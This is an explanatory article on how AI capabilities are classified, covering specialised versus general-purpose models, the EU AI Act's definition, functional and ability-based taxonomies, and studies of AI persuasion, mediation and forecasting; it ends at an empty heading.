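# Types of AI capability, and whether specialised systems or general-purpose models will dominate

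## What makes an AI system specialised or general-purpose

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in what they can do and in how many things each can do. Chess programs and weather models each do one kind of task, and researchers call them specialised, or narrow. The models behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT can draft letters, write computer code and describe photographs, and researchers call them general-purpose. Researchers also sort AI more finely with capability taxonomies, which group abilities by function (such as prediction or text generation) or by the human abilities that a system matches.

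Developers designed many earlier AI systems for one task each. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a clear trend since then towards more general-purpose systems. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue for specialised systems instead. They reason that, with limited computing power, a system that concentrates on folding proteins will probably beat one that must also fold laundry. Whether AI will consist of many specialised systems or a few general-purpose models depends partly on performance, cost and design. It also depends on how people define a specialised system, and their definitions differ considerably.

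### Models, systems and training

Much of the confusion comes from people often using "model" and "system" interchangeably. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker et al., 2026) reviews how academic papers, laws and technical standards use the two words, then proposes a boundary between them. A model consists of its parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and its architecture, which is the plan of calculations that use those numbers. A system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and whatever else the builders connect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

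A task is a piece of work with a recognisable result, such as transcribing a recording. A capability is what a system can do, as distinct from what it tends to do, under stated conditions. For example, a chatbot can report last night's football scores only if it has a search engine.

Developers train general-purpose models in stages. In pretraining, they expose a network to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters whenever it makes an error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, selected dataset. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's outputs and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs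 more likely. The scores may come from human judges or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. A firm can fine-tune someone else's pretrained model instead of paying for pretraining itself, which is why so much specialised AI is built on general-purpose models.

### Breadth and strength

Breadth is the number and variety of tasks a system can do, and strength is how well it does them. A pocket calculator is very strong but very narrow. "Levels of AGI", a widely cited paper by Morris and colleagues, rates breadth and strength separately. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do whatever people can do with their minds. The paper's strength scale compares systems with skilled adults: "Competent" means the 50th percentile, "Expert" the 90th, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. Among narrow systems, the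 paper rates AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, as Virtuoso and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as Superhuman.

The scale of breadth is much cruder, with only two values, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to treating generality as a yes-or-no property. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses five levels of generality. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) makes a simpler change, adding a middle column called "Broad" for systems that handle diverse, complex tasks across several domains. Grading seems right, because many commercially important systems can do many tasks but nowhere near all of them.

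A graded scale still leaves open whether to count the tasks a system can do today or those it could learn. Goldfeder and colleagues separate AI that can do tasks "out of the box" from AI that can learn to do them, and would measure progress by how fast a system learns. Triguero, Molina and colleagues (2023) make a related distinction in *General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems (GPAIS)*. In their "closed world", the developer knows every task in advance, and adding one requires retraining the whole system. In their "open world", new tasks appear later, often with little data, and the system has to handle them using what it has already learned. A system with fifty fixed tasks might look broader than one with five, but it would still need retraining to do another.

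How broadly a model is trained is separate from how broadly it is used. A retailer may take a model trained on a large part of the internet and use it only to answer questions about parcels and refunds. Conversely, biologists have found many uses for models trained only on data about molecules. Someone who calls a product specialised may mean either its training or its use.

### Three kinds of specialised system

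Builders arrive at a specialised system by three routes, which differ in what happens to the model.

A purpose-built model is designed and trained from the start for one task or domain. The 2021 version of AlphaFold is the usual example. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute its gains to training and architectural choices made specifically for protein structure.

An adapted model is a general-purpose model trained further for one domain. Bengio and colleagues mention the possibility of fine-tuning a general-purpose model on a large collection of radiological images. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, but the model retains most of what it learned in pretraining.

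In a configured system, the builder gives an unaltered general-purpose model instructions, data and tools for one domain. An example is a customer-service chatbot that one company designs around another company's model.

Users often cannot tell adapted models from configured systems, but Sun and colleagues provide a principled way to distinguish them. They checked whether each part of a typical language-model product is a component made of trained parameters. Fine-tuning adapters (small sets of extra parameters attached to a frozen model) meet this criterion, so they belong to the model. System prompts (the standing instructions that a builder writes) and the databases from which a product retrieves documents while it answers do not. A law firm that fine-tunes a model on its case files therefore has a changed model, while a firm that lets an unchanged model search the same files has a new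 system around the same model. Sun and colleagues leave open the status of filters that block harmful outputs, which may contain trained parameters of their own.

Whether "specialised AI is winning" depends on whether "specialised" refers to configured systems, adapted models or purpose-built models. Suppose that a hundred hospitals each introduce an assistant for writing discharge letters, and that all the assistants run on the same two general-purpose models with different instructions. That adds a hundred specialised systems if configured systems count, but none if only purpose-built models do. If some hospitals later fine-tune their assistants, adapted models replace some of the configured systems, but every assistant is still based on one of the two general-purpose models. Those models lose business only when a hospital switches to a model trained from scratch for medical letters.

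### The European Union's definition

The distinction has legal consequences in the European Union. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 3(63) defines such a model as one that has "significant generality", can do many different tasks competently, and can be integrated by other developers into a variety of systems or applications. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping before release. It is narrower than a December 2022 draft, which listed functions such as image and speech recognition. Triguero and colleagues report that critics complained the draft would have covered simple image recognisers.

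Article 3(63) sets no numerical threshold, and developers cannot easily check whether a model has "significant generality". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add an indicative criterion. The model must have been trained with more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and be able to generate either language (as text or audio) or images or video from text. The Commission singles out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because in its view no other kind of output brings such a wide range of capabilities.

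According to the Commission, 10²³ FLOP is about what developers typically spend on training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. The arithmetic is easy to follow. For the common type of language model the guidelines give an approximation, which BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), a summary from the University of Trento, reproduces:

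C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with one billion parameters reaches the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, and one with 100 billion parameters reaches it after about 170 billion. C doesn't depend on what the tokens are about, so a model trained only on weather reports can have the same C as one trained on text about everything.

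The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and its guidelines describe hypothetical models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold, that are not general-purpose. These include models that transcribe speech, read text aloud, sharpen images, fill in damaged parts of pictures, compose songs from prompts or produce sound effects. They all meet the criterion's requirements for compute and output, but are excluded if they can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks. Models for chess, video games, weather or physical systems also exceed the compute threshold, but they do not produce the required kind of output. Conversely, a model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP counts as general-purpose if it competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. The threshold therefore serves as a first screen, but someone still has to judge how distinct the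 tasks are. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and basing law on such a judgement creates its own problems.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Very little fine-tuning uses close to that much, so adapting a model usually doesn't change its legal status.

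### The case of molecular models

Models that predict molecular structure are the hardest to classify. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and AlphaFold predicts that shape from the order of the amino acids. Goldfeder and colleagues consider it the archetypal specialist, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023) lists it as narrow AI, next to chess programs and image-recognition software. But Bengio and colleagues include its successor, AlphaFold 3, in a table of general-purpose AI, along with three other biological models (Evo 2, CellFM and Amplify) and GPT-5.

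The disagreement is partly because the two groups are describing different models. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the 2021 AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, whereas Bengio and colleagues have in mind models that cover "diverse classes" of molecules. But this difference can't fully explain the disagreement, because the reasoning Bengio and colleagues give for their choice would also apply to the 2021 AlphaFold. They point out that models trained to predict protein structure also help with predicting how proteins interact, finding the sites where small molecules bind, and designing cyclic peptides (short ring-shaped chains of amino acids).

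The main question is whether a system counts as general-purpose if it has to be adapted to new tasks. Triguero and colleagues compare four definitions of a general-purpose AI system, two of which differ on this point. One covers any system that can accomplish "or be adapted to accomplish" a range of distinct tasks. A later version drops the words about adaptation, on the ground that they allow too many degrees of freedom. It gives the example of BERT, an early language model that cannot easily do anything else once it has been fine-tuned for translation. Triguero and colleagues prefer a wider definition because they want to describe a field of research rather than single out the riskiest models. A protein model qualifies easily if adaptation counts, but under the narrower wording it has to do the various tasks without being adapted.

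The wide wording has a serious weakness as a way of sorting models, because developers can adapt almost any large network to another use. Bengio and colleagues also describe general-purpose AI as AI that is not specialised for "one specific function or domain", and every further use they list for protein models is within molecular biology. The Commission's criterion also suggests that protein models are specialised. It does not mention proteins, but a model that outputs molecular structures does not generate language, pictures or video, and it is more like the excluded models of physical systems than any of the included models.

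On balance, AlphaFold and AlphaFold 3 are purpose-built models. Their developers designed and trained them to predict molecular structure, so a good result from either is evidence for specialised systems. Evo 2, CellFM and Amplify are also purpose-built, since they are confined to biology. The argument from adaptability does show that a purpose-built model can serve as a foundation for other tools in its own domain.

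### Three senses of "dominate"

A forecast that one kind of AI will "dominate" can mean at least three things. The first is that it will perform best at a task, such as predicting protein structures with the fewest errors or reading X-rays most accurately. The second is that it will have the largest share of use and spending. The third is that people will build most other systems on it. Testing the first requires test results, the second requires figures on users and revenue, and the third requires a record of which products are built on which models.

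Which type of AI dominates may well depend on whether we measure performance, use or spending. A purpose-built model can be the best in the world at predicting protein structures but account for very little AI use, because few people need a protein structure. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading general-purpose systems every week. The retailer's chatbot is harder to classify. A survey of what businesses buy may list it as a specialised product, even though the retailer pays for a general-purpose model, directly or through a supplier. Purpose-built models might hold the records in a number of sciences while most spending goes to configured systems, nearly all of them built on a handful of general-purpose models. That outcome would support both Goldfeder and colleagues' claim about performance and a general-purpose developer's claim to have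 won the market.

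## Classifying AI by function: prediction, generation, manipulation and coordination

Besides breadth, people sort AI by function, meaning what a system produces or brings about. Four functions come up often. Prediction estimates something unknown, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Generation makes new text, images, sound or code. Manipulation changes something outside the system, either by handling physical objects or influencing people. Coordination brings the actions or views of several parties into line. They come from separate fields, including statistics, robotics, the psychology of persuasion and the study of collective decisions. This section groups them for convenience, and the established schemes divide AI differently.

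| Function | Input | Output | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Data about a case | A label, number or probability | Distance from the true answer |
| Generation | A prompt or an example | New text, images, sound or code | Whether it works, or how people rate it |
| Manipulation of objects | Sensor readings and a goal | Movements of an arm or hand | Whether the object ends up as intended |
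| Influence on people | A target belief or action, and what the person writes | Messages | Change in belief or behaviour, compared with a control group |
| Coordination | Views, plans or actions of several parties | A joint statement, plan or allocation | Whether the parties accept it, or do better than they would without it |

Of the four functions, prediction has the most exact measures. A common measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

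Prediction and generation are kinds of output, whereas manipulation and coordination are kinds of effect. One system can therefore perform several functions at once. For example, when a chatbot persuades someone to get vaccinated, the text it generates also influences that person.

### Other functional schemes

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI system partly by its outputs, which it lists as "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". It added "content" when it revised the definition. The listed outputs overlap. For example, a streaming service's prediction that a viewer will like a film becomes a recommendation when the service displays the film, and a decision when the service plays it automatically. Manipulation and coordination are not on the list, but they fit a later clause, which covers the influence of outputs on "physical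 or virtual environments".

In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb contrast prediction, which means using available information to produce missing information, with judgement, which means working out how much each possible outcome matters. Suppose a bank's model gives a card payment a 5% chance of being fraudulent. If a fraud costs the bank £500, letting the payment through has an expected cost of £25. If blocking an honest customer costs £20 in lost goodwill, blocking has an expected cost of £19, so the bank should block the payment. If the lost goodwill is £30, the expected cost of blocking rises to £28.50, so the bank should let the payment through. The model's prediction is the same in both cases, and the bank has to supply the costs. This contrast helps in dividing work between software and people, but it does not distinguish kinds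 of AI.

In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish generative AI from predictive AI. By predictive AI they mainly mean systems that forecast what individuals will do so that an institution can make decisions about them, such as software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. This category is narrower than prediction in general, since it leaves out most weather models. They are much more sceptical of predictive AI than of generative AI, because people's futures are hard to predict however good the software is.

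In *The myth of the monolith*, Kerry and Mishra (2025) sorted more than 20,000 AI tasks into domains and subdomains. They took their data from the leaderboards of Papers with Code, a website that recorded the best results on AI benchmarks (standard tests). Their classification reflects what researchers test, from medical diagnosis to game playing, so it leaves out any function without benchmarks, however many people use it. Kerry and Mishra also report that generative tools are absorbing functions that once needed separate models. Customer-service chatbots, for example, increasingly use a generative model to classify requests and retrieve documents as well as to write replies.

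Other schemes are more detailed or more abstract. A University of Sydney framework has seven capabilities, each building on those below it: recognition, classification, prediction, recommendation, automation, generation and interaction. Language models don't fit this order, because they generate text directly from predictions, without recommendation or automation in between. *AI Use Taxonomy* (Theofanos, Choong and Jensen, 2024) classifies the outcomes of activities that people and AI carry out together, whatever technique the AI uses.

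### How language models generate text by prediction

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of these probabilities:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ is the first token, wₙ is the last, and the vertical bar means "given". Take the text "Dogs chase cats", and treat each word as one token. Suppose that the model gives "Dogs" a probability of 0.01 as the first word, "chase" a probability of 0.05 after "Dogs", and "cats" a probability of 0.4 after "Dogs chase". Then:

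P(Dogs chase cats) = 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.0002

To write "Dogs chase cats", a language model first computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, and adds it to the text. Once the software has drawn "Dogs", the model computes new probabilities for the second word, and the software draws again. This repeats until the software draws a special token that marks the end. Each word affects the probabilities of the words after it. If the software had drawn "bark" instead of "chase", "cats" would have been a very unlikely third word.

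Pretraining uses the same probabilities. The text already exists, so every prediction has a correct answer, and the penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In the example, the penalty is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92, for "cats" and −ln 0.01, or about 4.61, for "Dogs". Training reduces the average penalty over a vast number of tokens. Many image generators also work by repeated prediction. They start with random noise and, at each step, estimate which part of the picture is noise and remove some of it.

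In pretraining, prediction and generation are the same thing, but they differ in their outputs and in how people judge errors. A weather forecast is wrong if it doesn't match the weather, which happens regardless of the forecast, whereas a birthday poem has no true version to compare it with. Reinforcement learning makes prediction and generation differ further. It raises the probability of outputs that score well, so the model's probabilities no longer estimate how a typical text would continue.

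The same model can both predict and generate. If a shop asks a chatbot whether a review is favourable, the chatbot generates the word "yes" or "no", and the shop can mark the answer right or wrong like any other prediction. The distinction remains useful for choosing a test, since a forecast has to be compared with an outcome and a poem has to be judged by readers, but it is much less useful for classifying models.

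### Handling objects and influencing people

In writing about AI, "manipulation" can mean either handling physical objects or influencing people. The OECD uses it in the first sense in its AI Capability Indicators, which compare AI with human skills in nine domains, and lists "Social interaction" separately. It puts current systems at level 2 for manipulation, which includes handling objects of various shapes and moderately pliable materials. Someone who reads in a summary that AI is weak at manipulation could easily mistake a finding about robots' physical skills for reassurance about propaganda.

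When the target is a person, manipulation also differs from persuasion. Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication. Manipulation, in the usual moral sense, does this by bypassing the person's own judgement, for example through deception or by exploiting fear or loneliness. A survey before and after a conversation can measure how far someone's opinion changed, but not whether manipulation changed it, so researchers also have to examine what the persuader wrote.

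Most of the experiments measure persuasion, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises several. One large set of experiments from 2025 found that factual richness mattered more than model size or tailoring messages to the individual. The evidence on tailoring conflicts, since a 2024 study found that messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

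### AI against expert human persuaders

The most thorough comparison with human experts is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a typed conversation with a randomly assigned persuader. The conversation typically lasted about 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

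The AI persuaders were general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, configured with instructions to persuade by providing information. The human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten positions themselves, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

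| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching lasted eight hours. Debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. They went on to use 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their improvement of about one point was not statistically significant. (AI's lead over the coached group comes from the second experiment alone, while the other leads pool the first three.)

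AI models were no more persuasive than coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held them to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Without limits, the models averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Because the limits changed length, speed and the number of claims together, the experiment is better evidence that the amount of output matters than that claims in particular do, but a person typing by hand can't match the unrestricted models on either.

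In the fourth experiment, one of the models competed with 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The experiments involved strangers typing to paid volunteers, and a friend or a family doctor might do better than any of these persuaders.

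The models were instructed to give information, which counts against calling their persuasion manipulation. But participants could barely tell when the information was wrong. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. An operator who wanted to deceive people would therefore meet little resistance from them.

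Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. Hackenburg and colleagues show that AI outperforms trained people at persuasion in general, at least in text. But giving a few pence of a bonus to a children's charity is hardly acting against one's self-interest, so the narrower forecast is still largely untested.

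### Coordination and AI mediators

Coordination is a property of a group, or of a mediator's effect on a group, rather than of any single output. For example, two warehouse robots coordinate if neither blocks the other's way, and you can't tell whether they do by inspecting only one robot's route. For people, the usual test is whether they accept a common position or plan.

The best-known experiment on AI mediation used the "Habermas Machine", which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the experiment took place in April and May 2023 with 5,734 UK residents. The system combines two language models, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Participants write down their opinions, then one model drafts candidate statements for the group and the other predicts how far participants would endorse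 each one. Participants criticise the statement they receive, and the system revises it. Coordination here consists of generation and prediction applied to several people at once.

More than 56% of participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to those of human mediators. This is a modest majority, and participants can prefer a statement without reaching agreement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that "common ground" in this work means propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them deeply. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) adds that the machine does not inform participants about the issue, so a misinformed group may well agree on something false.

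A more basic objection is that consensus is the wrong goal for the system. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas never proposed organising discussion around that goal. People also may not want an AI mediator. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, and sceptics of AI were especially reluctant. The participants saw no AI-written statements, so the study measured their attitudes to the idea of AI facilitation, not to its results.

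Later work has looked at how to include more people in deliberation. The political scientist James Fishkin described a trilemma between participation, quality of discussion and equality. For example, a small citizens' assembly can discuss an issue properly but leaves nearly everyone out. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediators can combine thousands of opinions, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would save time but make success harder to measure, because a statement that satisfies the representatives may not satisfy the people they represent.

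### Recommender systems and self-driving cars

Recommender systems, which choose what people see on shopping sites and social media, show how much a functional label depends on the measure of success. A video site's recommender estimates how likely a viewer is to watch each video and displays the most likely ones. Engineers who compare those estimates with what the viewer then watches are treating the system as a predictor, while those who tune it to increase the hours people spend on the site are measuring its influence. The hours might rise because the system has identified viewers' tastes or because it has changed them, and a record of clicks would look similar in both cases.

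Within a second, a self-driving car predicts where a cyclist will be, generates a path, and adjusts that path to fit in with other drivers at a junction. In the OECD's terms its main output is a decision, and in the University of Sydney's framework it counts as automation. None of the four functions properly covers the driving itself, because robotics researchers generally use "manipulation" to mean handling objects and treat movement from place to place as a separate problem.

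The car is still specialised. Kerry and Mishra note that most autonomous-driving systems use models tuned for driving, not general-purpose language models. A system can therefore perform many functions without being general-purpose, as a car does when it predicts, plans and coordinates only on roads. Conversely, developers sometimes use a general-purpose model for just one function.

### Language models in forecasting tournaments

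Forecasting tournaments are a clear case of this. Entrants give probabilities for future events, such as whether a company will file for a stock-market listing by a certain date, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcome is known. Most AI entrants (usually called bots) are configured systems with a harness, the software that manages a model's context, tools and repeated attempts.

The forecasting website Metaculus publishes the instructions for its own bots. Each bot receives the question, the rules for deciding the answer and a summary of recent news. It must consider how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how each outcome might come about, and then write a percentage. The forecast is therefore generated text. Only this written percentage counts towards the score, and it is different from the probabilities the bot uses to choose each token.

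In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared a team of leading bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The bots scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Zero means equal performance, and negative scores favour the professionals. In the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025, the score was −20.03. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot.

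Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that later in the year, on 5 September, AI took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a competition between people and bots that no AI had won before. That summer, forecasters on the site had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning, according to Astral Codex Ten. However, the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and entrants had to forecast only about four months ahead.

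Evidence from another benchmark, ForecastBench, is more disputed. It compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from those. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in that round worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally do better in teams. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts.

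Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices imply probabilities. In an earlier analysis, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. Dominus (2026) found that no ForecastBench entrant clearly beat the prices it received, after allowing for the number of entrants tested. This counts against strong claims for AI, but the superforecasters' median forecast did not clearly beat the prices either.

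The tournament results suggest that the best bots roughly match very good human forecasters on short-range questions. They do not show that AI is clearly better, so they do not refute the other half of Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at predicting geopolitical events such as elections. Other kinds of question may be harder for AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, in a test about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash.

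*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI start-up Preseen, argues that AI still has worse judgement than people, meaning a worse feel for how things tend to go. (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb use "judgement" for something else, how much outcomes matter.) He says AI makes up for this with research, and can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents. As in the persuasion experiments, much of AI's strength appears to come from handling more information in less time.

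The harness's contribution is less certain. At least one of Metaculus's own bots, which all use the same simple instructions, reached the top ten in every tournament before spring 2026, when none did. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts unmodified general-purpose models about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems. With a lead that short, a start-up with a better harness has to keep improving it, or the next general-purpose model will catch up. A good harness also doesn't have to be expensive. Jeffrey Liang, who built the bot that won the Metaculus Cup, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and he beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

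## Classifying AI by human abilities

Another way to classify AI is by the human abilities it matches, such as memory, reasoning or social understanding. Evaluators who do this usually start from psychology, because psychologists have long studied what a person's score on one test implies about their performance on others. For AI, a score on one task implies much less. Hernández-Orallo, in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, points out that computers became superhuman at chess in the late 1990s, but AI took another 20 years to match people at Go, and did so with a completely different approach.

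Psychologists distinguish abilities from skills. An ability is a general capacity, such as spatial reasoning, that allows someone to acquire skills, such as reading maps. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) taxonomy, a widely used list of abilities, has three tiers. The bottom tier contains many narrow abilities. The middle tier has ten broad ones, including short-term memory, visual processing and fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems). The top tier is a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in people's scores across many tests.

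Borrowing from psychology also has practical advantages. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* notes that a modern economy involves thousands or tens of thousands of distinct work tasks, most of which need several abilities at once, whereas a list of basic abilities is short. Human abilities change slowly, so they provide a stable scale for measuring AI as it improves. They are also easier to understand than benchmark results. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which scored 0.893 on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, a score that most policymakers would struggle to interpret.

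### Fourteen abilities for people and machines

Psychologists derived the CHC taxonomy from human test results, so it may group abilities that go together in people but not in machines. Hernández-Orallo and Vold tried to avoid this in 2019 by combining lists of abilities from psychology, animal research and AI. They kept two abilities separate if a system could conceivably master one and fail at the other. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner can find its way around a flat without understanding language.

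Their list has 14 abilities:

- **Perception and movement:** visual processing, auditory processing, sensorimotor interaction, navigation, and attention and search.
- **Thinking and learning:** memory, planning, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning.
- **Language and social life:** comprehension and expression, communication, emotion and self-control, and understanding other minds.
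- **Self-assessment:** metacognition, which means knowing one's own abilities and limits, such as how likely an answer is to be right.

(The four groups are only for ease of reading. Hernández-Orallo and Vold list the abilities without them.)

Hernández-Orallo proposes that experts judge which abilities each benchmark draws on, and then which abilities each job needs, because a test that measures only one ability in every kind of subject is very hard to build. This links benchmarks to jobs, but it does not show how good AI is at each ability, since different systems hold the records on different benchmarks. For instance, the best system for recognising pictures is not the one that wins at robot football. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues therefore used a map of this kind, which they built in 2020, to track how much research each ability was attracting. Expert judgement cannot settle whether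 AI models' scores group into these 14 abilities, which is a statistical question.

### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators go further and rate AI on each ability. The OECD developed them with a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts, and published a trial version in June 2025. Each of the nine indicators is a five-level scale. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as retrieving web pages, and level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability. To reach a level, a system must reliably show most of what that level's description requires. The experts used test results where they could, but the OECD acknowledges that social interaction and creativity lack formal tests, so those ratings depend more on judgement. A technical report also contains a draft tenth indicator, for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the trial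 version.

The ratings describe the best AI of November 2024, so they are now a historical record. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* placed four domains at level 3 and five at level 2:

| Domain | Level | Leading or typical systems |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models such as GPT-4o |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models and related generative AI |
| Vision | 3 | Machine-vision systems |
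| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic systems, for example for planning logistics |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o, and robots such as Sony's AIBO |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms in factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation |

The table describes the best system in each domain, and no single system had all nine ratings. The creativity rating rested on AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, shogi and Go and found strategies that surprised experts. The OECD's experts rated language models one level lower because they thought that reliance on human text kept the models from producing anything very different from what people already knew. On problem solving, *From PISA to AI* puts language models at level 1, behind symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules written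 by programmers. A reader who took the table to describe ChatGPT would therefore have overestimated it in at least two domains, not counting those that involve robots.

The creativity rating is questionable. The OECD's description of level 3 includes integrating ideas across domains, but AlphaZero only plays board games. A language model can combine domains, for example by writing a sonnet about chess. The experts seem to have given more weight to the originality of AlphaZero's moves than to the range of its abilities.

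Level 3 on one scale is also not equivalent to level 3 on another. The OECD's experts put what AI had already achieved on the lower levels and what remained on the upper ones, which helps explain why every domain was rated 2 or 3. They disagreed about how hard the remaining problems were. Hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false information, disappears at level 5 on the knowledge scale, but the critical evaluation of knowledge that would help prevent it appears at level 3 on the metacognition scale. The OECD adds that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts.

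The OECD planned a first update for early 2026 that would cover newer "reasoning" models such as o3 and DeepSeek's R1. In June 2026, the page for its *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project had a new measure of occupations but no revised ratings.

### Using abilities to define AGI

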